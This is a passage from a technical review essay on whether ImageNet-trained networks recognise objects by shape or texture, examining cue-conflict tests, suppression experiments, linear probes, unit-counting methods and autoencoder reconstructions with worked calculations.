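| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
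| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from the filter. Burgert and colleagues concluded from this that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the texture answers in the cue-conflict experiment may also have reflected local shape. People also lost the most accuracy from the finer shuffle, but much less than the network did.

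The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the modern one trained for longer and on more heavily altered photographs, and it kept more than twice as much accuracy after the finer shuffle. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two other convolutional networks, did not show this improvement despite elaborate training. CLIP, a transformer that learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people on every measure except colour, where EfficientNet was very slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues caution that modern networks often train on pictures with pieces cut out or swapped, so some of their resistance to shuffling could come from training on that kind of damage.

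The pattern also depends on the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five sets of medical images and five sets of satellite and aerial images, and rescaled the scores to allow for different numbers of classes:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Greyscale conversion was especially damaging for most of the medical sets, where colour can carry diagnostic information, as in stained tissue or skin lesions. It could not affect the chest X-rays, which were already grey. Suppressing texture caused a large loss in all five satellite sets, presumably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. This loss is also a check on the method, because a bilateral filter too weak to disturb any network would make every network appear independent of texture. The filter used here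 was evidently strong enough to disturb some.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The conclusion about local shape depends on comparing 28% with 80%, and that comparison is fair only if the shuffle removed local shape about as thoroughly as the filter removed texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the shuffle was much more thorough. They scored each treatment on how much texture (local contrast and fine detail) and shape (edges in the right places) it left. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The researchers acknowledge that their treatments only reduce a cue and that some texture remains visible after filtering, but with about half the texture left, a network that relied on texture could have kept much of its accuracy.

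Patch shuffling also damages texture, as a little arithmetic shows. (The figures in this paragraph are a calculation, not a published result.) The largest BagNet classifies images using windows 33 pixels wide. In a 224-pixel image such a window fits in 224 − 33 + 1 = 192 positions across and as many down. Each square of a 6 × 6 grid is 37 pixels wide, ignoring two leftover pixels, so the window fits inside a square in only 37 − 33 + 1 = 5 positions across. Six squares give 30 positions out of 192, and the same holds vertically:

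$$\left(\frac{30}{192}\right)^2 \approx 0.02 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{126}{192}\right)^2 \approx 0.43$$

In the coarser shuffle, a 3 × 3 grid, each 74-pixel square has room for 42 window positions along each side, and about 43% of the windows remain uncut. The finer shuffle leaves only about 2% of them uncut, but it spares more of the smaller windows, about 37% of those 17 pixels wide and 65% of those 9 pixels wide.

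Shuffling a photograph of a cat puts many pieces of fur next to pieces of carpet, which disrupts the texture, although the texture survives where fur lands next to fur. The low score after the finer shuffle could therefore come from the loss of local shape, of medium-sized texture, or of both. The shuffled images scored 100% for texture in Burgert and colleagues' check on their treatments. That check would not have detected a loss of medium-sized texture, because the seams between squares add contrast and fine detail, and the texture score is capped at 100%.

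The seams between shuffled squares also lower accuracy. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders between squares from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph, as a grid of lines two pixels wide. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 lost 46% of its accuracy when only the lines were added and 93% when the squares were shuffled, so the lines alone caused almost half of the loss. Burgert and colleagues point out that the lines also interrupt real edges, so the loss is not purely an artefact. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, lost only 9% of its accuracy with the lines and 65% with shuffling. The artefact is therefore a more serious problem for the older ResNet-50, which the dispute is mostly about.

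The choice of photographs may have helped that network as well. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they are probably unusually easy to recognise even after a cue is removed. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept on average 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% without texture, which is still a substantial loss. Removing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture for 88% of the classes. Several of the exceptions make sense, such as zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which depended unusually little on local shape. The 0.5 threshold made less difference. When Burgert and colleagues counted the network's top answer instead, the score after the finer shuffle rose from 28% to 36% and stayed far below the others.

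A different way of suppressing the cues reverses the order. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, removed texture by edge-enhancing diffusion, which lets colours spread along edges but hardly across them. After 16,384 steps, the image is mostly smooth patches of colour with clear borders. To remove shape, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a piece from a random place in the same image. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, correctly classified 99% of the original photographs, 85% of the scrambled ones and 33% of those without texture. VGG-19 correctly classified 77% of the scrambled images and 23% of those without texture.

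The cells were about as large on average as the squares in a 6 × 6 grid, so the size of the pieces cannot explain why scrambling reduced accuracy so little. The random filling may have helped, because an informative piece, such as a face, can appear more than once. The direction of the cuts seems to matter too. Average accuracy across 43 networks was 85% with irregular cells, 69% with an 8 × 8 grid of squares and 34% with diamonds of a similar size. A diamond contains about as much texture, and as much local shape, as a square of the same area. If turning the grid by 45 degrees halves the accuracy, the score after shuffling depends heavily on something other than the cue that shuffling is meant to remove.

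The safer conclusion is that the ranking of texture and local shape depends on how strongly and in what way one removes them, not that Heinert and colleagues have the right order and Burgert and colleagues the wrong one. Diffusion strong enough to erase fur probably also erases eyes and whiskers, and it produces smooth, cartoon-like images unlike anything in ImageNet. Neither pair of experiments matched the strength of the two treatments, and it is unclear what a match would mean for such different cues.

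Even a perfect measure of reliance would not refute the original claim, which was about preference. The people in the table kept 97% of their accuracy when global shape was disrupted, even though people overwhelmingly choose shape when it conflicts with texture. They can recognize a cat from its head without seeing its whole outline. Similarly, ResNet-50's 80% shows that it can usually classify images without the texture that the filter removed, but not that it ignores texture when texture is present. Burgert and colleagues are right to separate reliance from preference, but doing so weakens the claim in their title. Geirhos and colleagues used "biased" to mean a preference, which the suppression experiment didn't measure.

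### The ratio and its replacement

Kim and colleagues object to the scoring as well as to the pictures. Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how often the network recognises the shape or the texture at all. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%, although the first rarely recognises either cue. A rise in shape bias is also ambiguous, because the network may have become better at recognising shape or merely worse at recognising texture.

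Networks recognize cue-conflict images poorly. Kim and colleagues report that when ImageNet-trained convolutional networks can give any of their labels, they identify the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. When the choice is limited to the categories in the test, the figures rise to 20% for shape and 30% for texture, because removing the other labels promotes whatever ranked below them. If a network's top three labels are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit isn't an option, the test records the answer as "cat".

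Those averages suggest that limiting the labels raises the share of shape answers from 4/25 (16%) to 20/50 (40%). The results for individual networks in the same paper show a much smaller change. ResNet-50's shape bias is 19% with all labels and 22% with the limited set, and VGG-16's is 10% and 11%. The limit therefore doesn't explain the preference for texture, at least in these two networks. It is also a reasonable limit, because people in the experiment had only 16 answers to choose from.

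The proposed replacement, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate pictures for each cue and scores the rank of the correct label among all the labels. For $N$ shape pictures, where $r_{\text{shape},i}$ is the rank of the correct label for picture $i$, the network's shape sensitivity is

$$S_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}$$

Texture sensitivity, $S_{\text{texture}}$, is the same average over the texture pictures. Suppose a network ranks the correct label 1st, 2nd and 10th for three shape pictures. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53, while plain accuracy would count only the first picture. If the ranks for three texture pictures are 1st, 4th and 4th, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.50.

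Kim and colleagues also compute a texture preference, $S_{\text{texture}}/(S_{\text{shape}} + S_{\text{texture}})$, which is 0.48 in this example. A network with all six ranks ten times worse would have the same preference, but its sensitivities, 0.053 and 0.050, would distinguish it from this one.

The shape pictures are white contours on black, taken from photographs of objects with a distinctive form, such as clocks and hourglasses. The texture pictures are made of rearranged patches from inside objects with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. People correctly identify 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures, and find both much easier to identify than the cues in stylised images.

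On this test the basic ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. (Kim and colleagues' sensitivities for it, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give a texture preference of 0.50.) The test seems to detect a real difference between networks. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which cannot combine distant parts of a contour, scores 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture. ResNet-50 is therefore much better than a BagNet at recognising objects from contours alone, which fits the earlier finding that the two are only partly alike.

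However, Kim and colleagues use "preference" in a different sense from the cue-conflict experiment, because no picture in their test contains two competing cues. A score near 0.5 means that ResNet-50 recognises the contours of an hourglass about as well as it recognises a rearranged strawberry. It doesn't show how the network would classify an hourglass with the surface of a strawberry. The 0.49 and the 0.77 measure different things, so both could be correct.

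The balance also depends on which ten categories represent each cue. Harder shapes would lower the shape score and raise the texture preference even if the network stayed the same. VGG-19, for example, has a shape sensitivity of 0.61 on these contours but almost always failed on the outline drawings of Baker and colleagues. Kim and colleagues chose their categories deliberately, arguing that some surfaces, such as a boat's, are too plain to be useful texture cues. That is a fair criticism of the original 16 categories, but selecting categories this way limits how well the new score applies to ordinary objects, many of which have neither a unique outline nor a unique surface.

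Their own experiments on 32 ResNet-50s with different training show this limit. They predicted that four kinds of training, such as adding distorted textures, would increase the preference for shape. All four did so significantly on the chosen categories, but none did on less distinctive ones. They also report that scores based on Burgert and colleagues' method do not match these predictions, and they count this against the method.

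But the predictions used to validate REFINED-BIAS rest partly on intuition. One was that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it, should not change a network's preference for shape or texture. Heinert and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarially trained networks more biased towards shape. If that work is right, REFINED-BIAS passed this part of its validation because it failed to detect a real effect.

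### What survives of the original claim

When Kim and colleagues ran the cue-conflict images again, 22% of the ResNet-50 answers that matched either cue matched the shape, the same share that Geirhos and colleagues had found. Nothing in either critique suggests that networks don't answer this way on these images. But "texture" is now a doubtful name for the cue they follow, because that cue includes colours, contours and fragments of objects, and covers more of the image than the shape does.

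The test probably exaggerated the difference between people and networks, because people could not recognize many of the textures and the icons may have led them to choose shape when they were unsure. But there is no sign that the difference disappears without these problems. In the suppression experiment, which used neither icons nor style transfer, people kept 76% of their accuracy after the finer shuffle, while the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. Whether that shuffle removed local shape, texture or both, the network depended much more than people did on intact small regions. Brendel and Bethge would have expected this result, as would Baker and colleagues.

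The test also seems to rank networks sensibly, even if the percentages themselves mean little. Across the 43 networks that Heinert and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between shape bias on cue-conflict images and accuracy on images without texture was 0.925. Their combined score, which also uses the scrambled images, had a correlation of 0.905, but this is weaker evidence because they chose that scrambling method after comparing how well several alternatives agreed with the cue-conflict results. Networks with a higher shape bias thus tend to be more accurate when texture is missing, so preference and reliance are related, though distinct.

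The broader claim, that networks trained on ImageNet recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture, has much less support. The cue-conflict experiment did not establish it, because the test images were not ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues have not refuted it, though, since their filter left half of the texture in place. The evidence for the older ResNet-50 is consistent with heavy use of all kinds of local detail, and the modern version, which has the same architecture, depends considerably less on such detail.

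## The case that networks encode shape but do not use it

A network that labels the elephant-skinned cat "elephant" may still encode the cat's shape. On this view, a classifier's inner layers preserve shape, and the classifier relies more on texture because later layers give shape little weight or discard it. Researchers can't test this from the network's labels, so they have looked for shape information in its activations.

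### Reading shape from a frozen network

Hermann and colleagues used linear probes on AlexNet and ResNet-50. They trained both networks on ImageNet, froze the weights and ran them on the 1,200 cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. At any given layer, each image produces a list of activations $a$. The probe gives each of the 16 categories a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

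$$p_c = \frac{e^{\,w_c\cdot a + b_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{16} e^{\,w_k\cdot a + b_k}}$$

Training changes only the probe's weights $w$ and constants $b$, until the correct category tends to have the highest probability. A shape probe and a texture probe receive the same activations but different labels. The elephant-skinned cat is labelled "cat" for the shape probe and "elephant" for the texture probe. Hermann and colleagues held out about 40% of the images for testing, chosen so that the shape probe was tested on new examples of each shape and the texture probe on new examples of each texture.

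The table compares the probes on the last convolutional layer with the networks' own classifications of the same kind of image. Random guessing among 16 categories would give 6.25%.

| | Shape identified | Texture identified |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, probe | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet, own answers | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, probe | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, own answers | 15.7% | 44.9% |

The best evidence for the view that networks encode shape without using it comes from comparing their answers with what a probe can read from their activations. ResNet-50's answer matched the shape for fewer than one image in six, but a probe could read the shape from its activations for two in three. In AlexNet, shape was easier to read than texture, although the network's own answers matched the texture more often.

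However, the table exaggerates the gap. Each probe trained on about 700 stylised images and had only 16 answers to learn, whereas the networks trained on ordinary photographs with 1,000 labels. These advantages helped the texture probe too, which identified the texture 1.8 times as often as ResNet-50 did. A fairer comparison divides the shape accuracy by the sum of the shape and texture accuracies. For ResNet-50, this gives 45% for the probes (66.2/(66.2 + 80.9)) and 26% for the network's own answers, so shape still counts for less in the answers than in the activations.

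The probes also show where shape becomes harder to decode. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, texture accuracy rose from layer to layer but stayed below shape accuracy. In the fully connected layers that follow, where every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer, shape accuracy fell while texture accuracy kept rising. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell at the final pooling step, which replaces each filter's 7 × 7 map with its average.

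Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. The evidence for this is stronger in AlexNet than in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's average pooling has no trainable weights, so it discards the spatial arrangement of responses however the network is trained. It also leaves the probe with 49 times fewer numbers to work with. AlexNet's fully connected layers have trained weights, and texture is easier to read after them, which a loss of numbers alone would not explain.

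Even where a probe can decode shape, shape may account for little of the activity in a layer. Hermann and colleagues also labelled each cue-conflict image by a vote of the five images with the most similar activations in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 variant. The vote matched the texture but not the shape for 60.5% of the images, and the shape but not the texture for 4.3%. A probe can give large weights to the few activations that distinguish shapes, while the similarity measure behind the vote counts all activations equally. The probe and vote results are therefore compatible, but the vote is a better guide to which cue dominates the layer.

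### What an untrained network already encodes

A probe can find information that the network never uses, because the probe is trained separately, with its own labels. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested probes on Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights identified both the large and the small letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. The network had not been trained, so it cannot have been using either letter.

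Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to name one of the letters and ignore the other. Training made the relevant letter easier to decode from the network and the irrelevant letter harder. The irrelevant letter could still be decoded above chance, so a network trained to go by texture still encoded some shape. We should therefore expect any network to contain some leftover shape information, and finding it is little evidence of how the network was meant to work.

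The usual reply is to compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design, since anything above the untrained score must come from training. Hermann and colleagues give no such baseline for the cue-conflict images, so their 66.2% could in principle come mostly from ResNet-50's design. However, an untrained ResNet-50 scored only about 25% on the letters, much worse than AlexNet.

### Counting shape and texture units

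In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much of a layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They took photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that labels each object's pixels, and used style transfer to make five versions of each photograph, each with a different texture. A shape pair is the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture. A unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to both pictures in a shape pair, so its responses should correlate across many such pairs.

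Suppose a unit's responses to the first pictures of four shape pairs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and its responses to the second pictures are 3, 4, 1 and 2. The average is 2.5 in both cases. The correlation is the sum of the products of the deviations from that average, divided by the sum of the squared deviations:

$$\rho_{\text{shape}} = \frac{(1.5)(0.5) + (0.5)(1.5) + (-0.5)(-1.5) + (-1.5)(-0.5)}{1.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

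The two lists have the same spread, so one sum of squares is enough. If the responses to four texture pairs are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 4, 2, the products of their deviations from the mean sum to 0, so the correlation is 0. This unit encodes shape fairly well but does not encode texture. If its responses follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that the two responses in a shape pair share at least $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.6^2) \approx 0.32$ bits of information.

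The step from correlations to a number of units comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. For a layer of $N$ units with average correlations $\bar\rho_{\text{shape}}$ and $\bar\rho_{\text{texture}}$, the number of shape units is

$$N_{\text{shape}} = N\,\frac{e^{\bar\rho_{\text{shape}}}}{e^{\bar\rho_{\text{shape}}} + e^{\bar\rho_{\text{texture}}} + e^{1}}$$

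The texture count has $e^{\bar\rho_{\text{texture}}}$ on top, and the last term is a fixed allowance for everything else. If a layer had 100 units like the one above, the formula would give about 33 shape units, 18 texture units and 49 others. (Both papers describe sums of correlations and an allowance equal to $N$. In this layer that would set $e^{60}$ against $e^{100}$ and leave no shape units at all. The published counts make sense only with averages.)

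Islam and colleagues applied this to the 2,048 units in the last stage of ResNet-50 and of each BagNet. Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting instead of its own.

| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untrained | 268 | 872 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 284 | 825 |
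| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |

The networks rank in a sensible order. Among the trained networks, the BagNet with the smallest patches has the fewest shape units, and the network trained on stylised images, which has a strong shape bias, has the most. Deeper networks have slightly more than shallower ones, with 371 in ResNet-152. But it is odd that a BagNet, which cannot connect patches more than 9 pixels apart, has 276 shape units, and that an untrained network has 268.

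The formula assigns units to every cue, even one that no unit encodes. This is why it gave the toy layer 18 texture units when the texture correlation was zero. In a layer of 2,048 units with no correlation for either cue, it would assign 434 units to shape and 434 to texture. That is more than the 349 shape units it assigned in the ImageNet network.

Working backwards from the counts to the correlations gives a better idea of what the units do, though the resulting figures are a calculation, not a published result. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the average correlation is about 0.62 for texture pairs and −0.06 for shape pairs. The shape value is negative because of how the pairs are chosen. The two pictures in a shape pair always have different textures, out of only five, so if a unit responds only to texture, a strong response to the first picture makes a strong response to the second less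 likely. The correlation for such a unit is −1/4. Adding back a quarter of the texture correlation corrects for this and gives a shape correlation of about 0.10 for the ImageNet network, 0.40 for the network trained on stylised images, 0.02 for the untrained one and 0.01 for the 9-pixel BagNet.

On this reading, the method would count almost all of the BagNet's 276 "shape units" even if the network encoded no shape, and the ImageNet network does encode more shape than a BagNet, though not much more. This baseline also accounts for the result in the first stage of ResNet-50, where Islam and colleagues assign 12.5% of units to shape, the same share the formula gives for units that respond to texture alone. They acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on the images and on choices in the method, and defend only comparisons between networks, which still hold after correcting for the baseline.

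The pairs also determine what counts as shape. Islam and colleagues define it as an object's silhouette, but two stylised versions of one photograph also share a background, the object's position and many inner contours. A unit that responded to a vertical edge in the top left corner would count towards shape. The counts therefore measure sensitivity to whatever style transfer preserves, including a good deal of local shape.

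The method does reproduce the fall in shape information that the probes found in AlexNet. Between the last convolutional layer and the second fully connected layer, the share of shape units drops from 21.7% to 18.0%, while the share of texture units rises from 23.8% to 30.6%. In an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the share of shape units hardly changes between the same layers, going from 25.4% to 26.0%. The loss of shape therefore depends on how the network is trained.

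### Decoding object masks

Islam and colleagues also tested whether a layer contains an object's detailed outline. They froze a network and trained small decoders, each with three convolutional layers, on its last stage. One decoder marked each pixel as object or background (a binary mask), and another gave each pixel a category such as "horse" (a semantic mask). The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes and given as a percentage.

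| ResNet-50 | Binary mask | Semantic mask |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Trained on the masks themselves | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The ImageNet network came within three points of a network trained to produce binary masks. Most of this ability appeared early in training. In a separate run, the binary score rose from 58.0 to 77.1 in the first ten passes through ImageNet and reached only 79.4 by the end. An object's location could also be decoded from an earlier stage of the network than its category. With a simpler decoder, binary masks were as good from the fourth stage as from the fifth (70.8 and 70.6), while the semantic score rose from 33.9 to 50.9 between those stages.

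The texture-biased ImageNet network produced better masks than the shape-biased network, partly because the test used ordinary photographs, which the shape-biased network was not trained on. On stylised photographs, the shape-biased network did better, scoring 60.3 and 26.4 compared with 45.7 and 8.5 for the ImageNet network.

A good mask also does not require any unit to respond to the shape of the whole object. Feature maps keep the layout of the picture, so in a photograph of a cat on grass, a decoder can produce the cat's outline by marking fur as "object" and grass as "background", even if the network responds only to texture. The ImageNet network's large drop on stylised photographs suggests that its masks depended heavily on natural texture, although the change of image style may also have confused the decoder. These masks are therefore good evidence that the network encodes where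 objects are, but weak evidence that it encodes global shape.

### Testing whether the network uses it

To test whether a network uses what it encodes, researchers have to change the representation and measure the effect on the output. Islam and colleagues removed units from the last stage and scored the masks again. For the ImageNet network, removing the 300 units most specific to shape lowered the semantic score from 50.9 to 38.0. Removing the 300 most specific to texture lowered it to 37.6, and removing 300 units specific to neither lowered it to 40.0. Because these losses are so similar, it is hard to argue that the selected units have a special role. The test also measured the wrong output, since it scored the added decoder's masks rather than the network's own labels.

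*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) replaced the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, keeping all the other layers frozen. If the network encodes shape and the old last layer merely gave it too little weight, a new last layer should be able to correct this. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the way to the 81.4% reached by training the whole network on Stylized-ImageNet. The new layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%.

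The last layer seems to underuse shape, but most of the preference for texture comes from earlier layers. This fits the probe results, because ResNet-50's last layer receives its input after the average pooling that makes shape harder to read. Another result suggests that the last layer underuses shape. A ResNet-50 trained on both image sets and then again on ImageNet alone has a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's, although Islam and colleagues count more shape units in it (376 against 349).

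*Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) studied a different task, face recognition, and found that a late layer of a ResNet encoded many features of face shape and texture, but the final classification used only some of them. For one person, it mainly used one component of shape and one of texture. Such partial use seems to be normal, and it can affect both shape and texture.

Measuring how much networks rely on shape also helps show whether they use it, but Burgert and colleagues' suppression experiments were hard to interpret because the treatments differed in strength. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to put such treatments on a common scale. They measured how well a fixed set of hand-designed image features separated 16 categories, and how much each treatment reduced that separation.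 At similar reductions, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy when images were blurred than when they were bent out of shape. This would mean that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, as the encoded-but-unused view predicts.

The scale also has problems. Blurring erases fine edges as well as texture, while bending a picture leaves many local parts recognisable. Jiang and colleagues also fitted their scale, with up to 512 components, to the same 800 photographs they used for the test, which probably overstates how separable the undamaged categories are. Their result is evidence against the one from Burgert and colleagues, but it doesn't settle the order.

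The evidence about encoding is now stronger for vision transformers. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes linear probes, trained on 25 networks, that classify each patch of a picture as object or background. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary photographs, then tested them on pictures with the same outlines but random textures or colours in each region. A probe that depended on texture would fail this test. The probes lost no accuracy for several networks, but they lost a substantial amount for most networks trained to name objects. Probes on untrained networks did much worse even on ordinary photographs, which rules out the objection from random weights.

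The same experiments show that information can be present in a network's activations without contributing to whether a region is marked as object or background. Probes trained directly on symmetrical regions could find them in the activations, but the object-or-background probes showed no clear tendency to mark symmetrical regions as objects. In the best networks, the object-or-background probes almost always marked surrounded regions as objects. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether the networks' later outputs depend on any of this information.

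Deleting information from a representation could show whether the network uses it, provided the effect is measured on the network's own output. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports such a deletion experiment on depth, the distance of surfaces from the camera. Removing the direction in activation space identified by a depth probe raised the error by 49% to 165%, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. But the error appears to be that of the probe itself. If so, the result shows which direction the probe depends on and leaves open whether the network needs it.

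*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) intervenes on a shape cue more directly. People tend to see a convex region as the object and a concave one as the background. The researchers gave BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, a partly masked figure that set this tendency against another cue. They traced the outcome to a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out self-attention, and then scaled those heads' activations to try to change it. This tests whether the network uses the cue, but BEiT was filling in a picture rather than classifying it, so a classifier with similar heads might still label the elephant-skinned cat an elephant.

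## The case that autoencoder reconstructions reveal shape

Unlike a linear probe, which can find only what a researcher has labelled in advance, a reconstruction lets anyone see what the network kept. When an autoencoder rebuilds a photograph of a cat, the result often has the right outline but smeared fur. The code is too small to store the whole photograph, so the autoencoder seems to keep the shape and drop the texture. If so, networks can learn shape without labels, and the preference for texture may come from training them to classify.

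Part of this argument is sound. The decoder gets no information about the photograph except through the code. If the reconstruction shows the bend in this particular cat's tail, and other photographs would not have predicted that bend, the code must contain it. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. For a photograph $x$, its code $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$,

$$I(x;\hat{x}) \le I(x;z)$$

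where $I$ is mutual information, in bits. But the inequality works in one direction only. A code can contain a great deal that never reaches the picture, so smeared fur does not show that the code lacks fur.

Published work contains parts of this argument, but a search of papers and forum threads found nobody who makes the whole case. Gatopoulos and Tomczak (2020), in *Self-Supervised Variational Auto-Encoders*, expected one part of their code to capture an image's global structure and another to hold the missing detail. The blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* recommends codes that preserve the structure of objects but keep only the general character of a texture. Neither concludes that networks recognise objects by shape. The search also found no study that compares the cue a classifier uses with reconstructions of the same images.

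### What an autoencoder minimises

In the simplest autoencoder, training adjusts the encoder $E$ and the decoder $D$ together to make this quantity small:

$$L_{\text{AE}} = \sum_x \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between each pixel and its reconstruction, added up over all pixels and training images. The code usually contains fewer numbers than the image, so the network cannot pass on every pixel separately.

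A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness. For each image, the encoder outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, written $q(z|x)$, and the code is a random draw from it. If the decoder's pixel errors also follow a bell curve, with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the loss for one image is, apart from a constant,

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\frac{\lVert x - D(z) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

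The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far this image's bell curve is from a standard one, $p(z)$, that all images share. It is zero if every image has the standard curve, but then the codes carry no information. Storing a fact about the image means moving or narrowing the curve, which raises the second term. So a VAE tends to store a fact only if doing so lowers the first term by more.

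The KL term matters much less in the autoencoders behind modern image generators. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, developers usually scale it down by several orders of magnitude because it ruins the reconstructions at full strength. The main limits on the codes these autoencoders produce are the size of the codes and the difficulty of packing a lot of information into a few numbers.

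### Why surfaces come out smeared

Many images can share a code, or have codes too close together for the decoder to treat differently. Suppose that images $x_1, x_2, \dots$ share a code and occur in proportions $p_1, p_2, \dots$, which add up to 1. The decoder must output a single picture $d$ for all of them. Let $m = \sum_i p_i x_i$ be their average. The deviations from an average cancel out, so the expected error splits into two parts:

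$$\sum_i p_i \lVert x_i - d \rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i \lVert x_i - m \rVert^2 + \lVert m - d \rVert^2$$

Only the second part depends on $d$, and it is zero when $d = m$. The best output is therefore the average of all the images compatible with the code. If a pixel falls on a dark hair in half of these images and on a light hair in the other half, the best value for that pixel is a medium brown. Averaging like this over the whole cat produces smooth brown fur.

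The first part is the remaining error, the variance among images that share a code. The encoder can reduce it only by giving the same code to images that are alike pixel for pixel, and this determines what the code contains.

Outlines blur in the same way if the code leaves their position uncertain. Suppose an edge between a dark region (0.2) and a bright one (0.8) is equally likely to be in any of four adjacent positions. The three pixels between those positions then come out as 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65, which is a gradual ramp instead of a sharp edge. A crisp outline in such a reconstruction is therefore good evidence that the code specifies the outline's position closely.

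### An example with 100 pixels

Whether the encoder stores shape or texture first depends on the images. For example, an invented set of images could have 100 pixels per image, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A coin toss decides which half of each image has a brightness of 0.8, and the other half has a brightness of 0.2. A separate coin toss for each pixel then adds or subtracts 0.05 as texture.

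Without a code, the decoder's best output is a uniform 0.5, which gives a mean squared error per pixel of $0.3^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0925$. The table shows how much the error falls depending on which facts about the image the code contains.

| Stored in the code | Error that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0925 | – |
| The texture sign of one pixel | 0.092475 | 0.000025 |
| The texture signs of all 100 pixels | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
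| Which half is bright | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

The bit that records which side is bright reduces reconstruction error 3,600 times as much as a bit that records one pixel's texture. A one-bit code will therefore record the bright side, and the reconstruction will show two flat halves with a sharp border between them. This looks as if it came from a network that stores shape and ignores texture.

If the contrasts are reversed, the same loss favours texture. In this version, the two halves differ from medium grey by only 0.05, so one is 0.45 and the other 0.55, and regular stripes that add or subtract 0.3 cover the whole image. One coin toss sets the phase of the stripes, which determines which of them are light. Storing the phase reduces the error by 0.09, while storing which half is lighter reduces it by only 0.0025. The one-bit code will therefore store the phase, and the reconstruction will show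 the stripes but not the border between the halves.

Encoding contrast reduces squared error most per bit when the contrast is both large and predictable, because a few bits then fix the brightness of many pixels. If the stripes were replaced by a random texture of plus or minus 0.3 per pixel, encoding each sign would reduce the error by $0.09/100 = 0.0009$, which is less than the 0.0025 for the faint border. In photographs, large and predictable contrast often occurs at the boundary of an object, such as a dark cat against a white wall. But it can also come from a shadow or the stripes of a zebra, and encoding the outline of a brown cat on a brown carpet may reduce the error very little.

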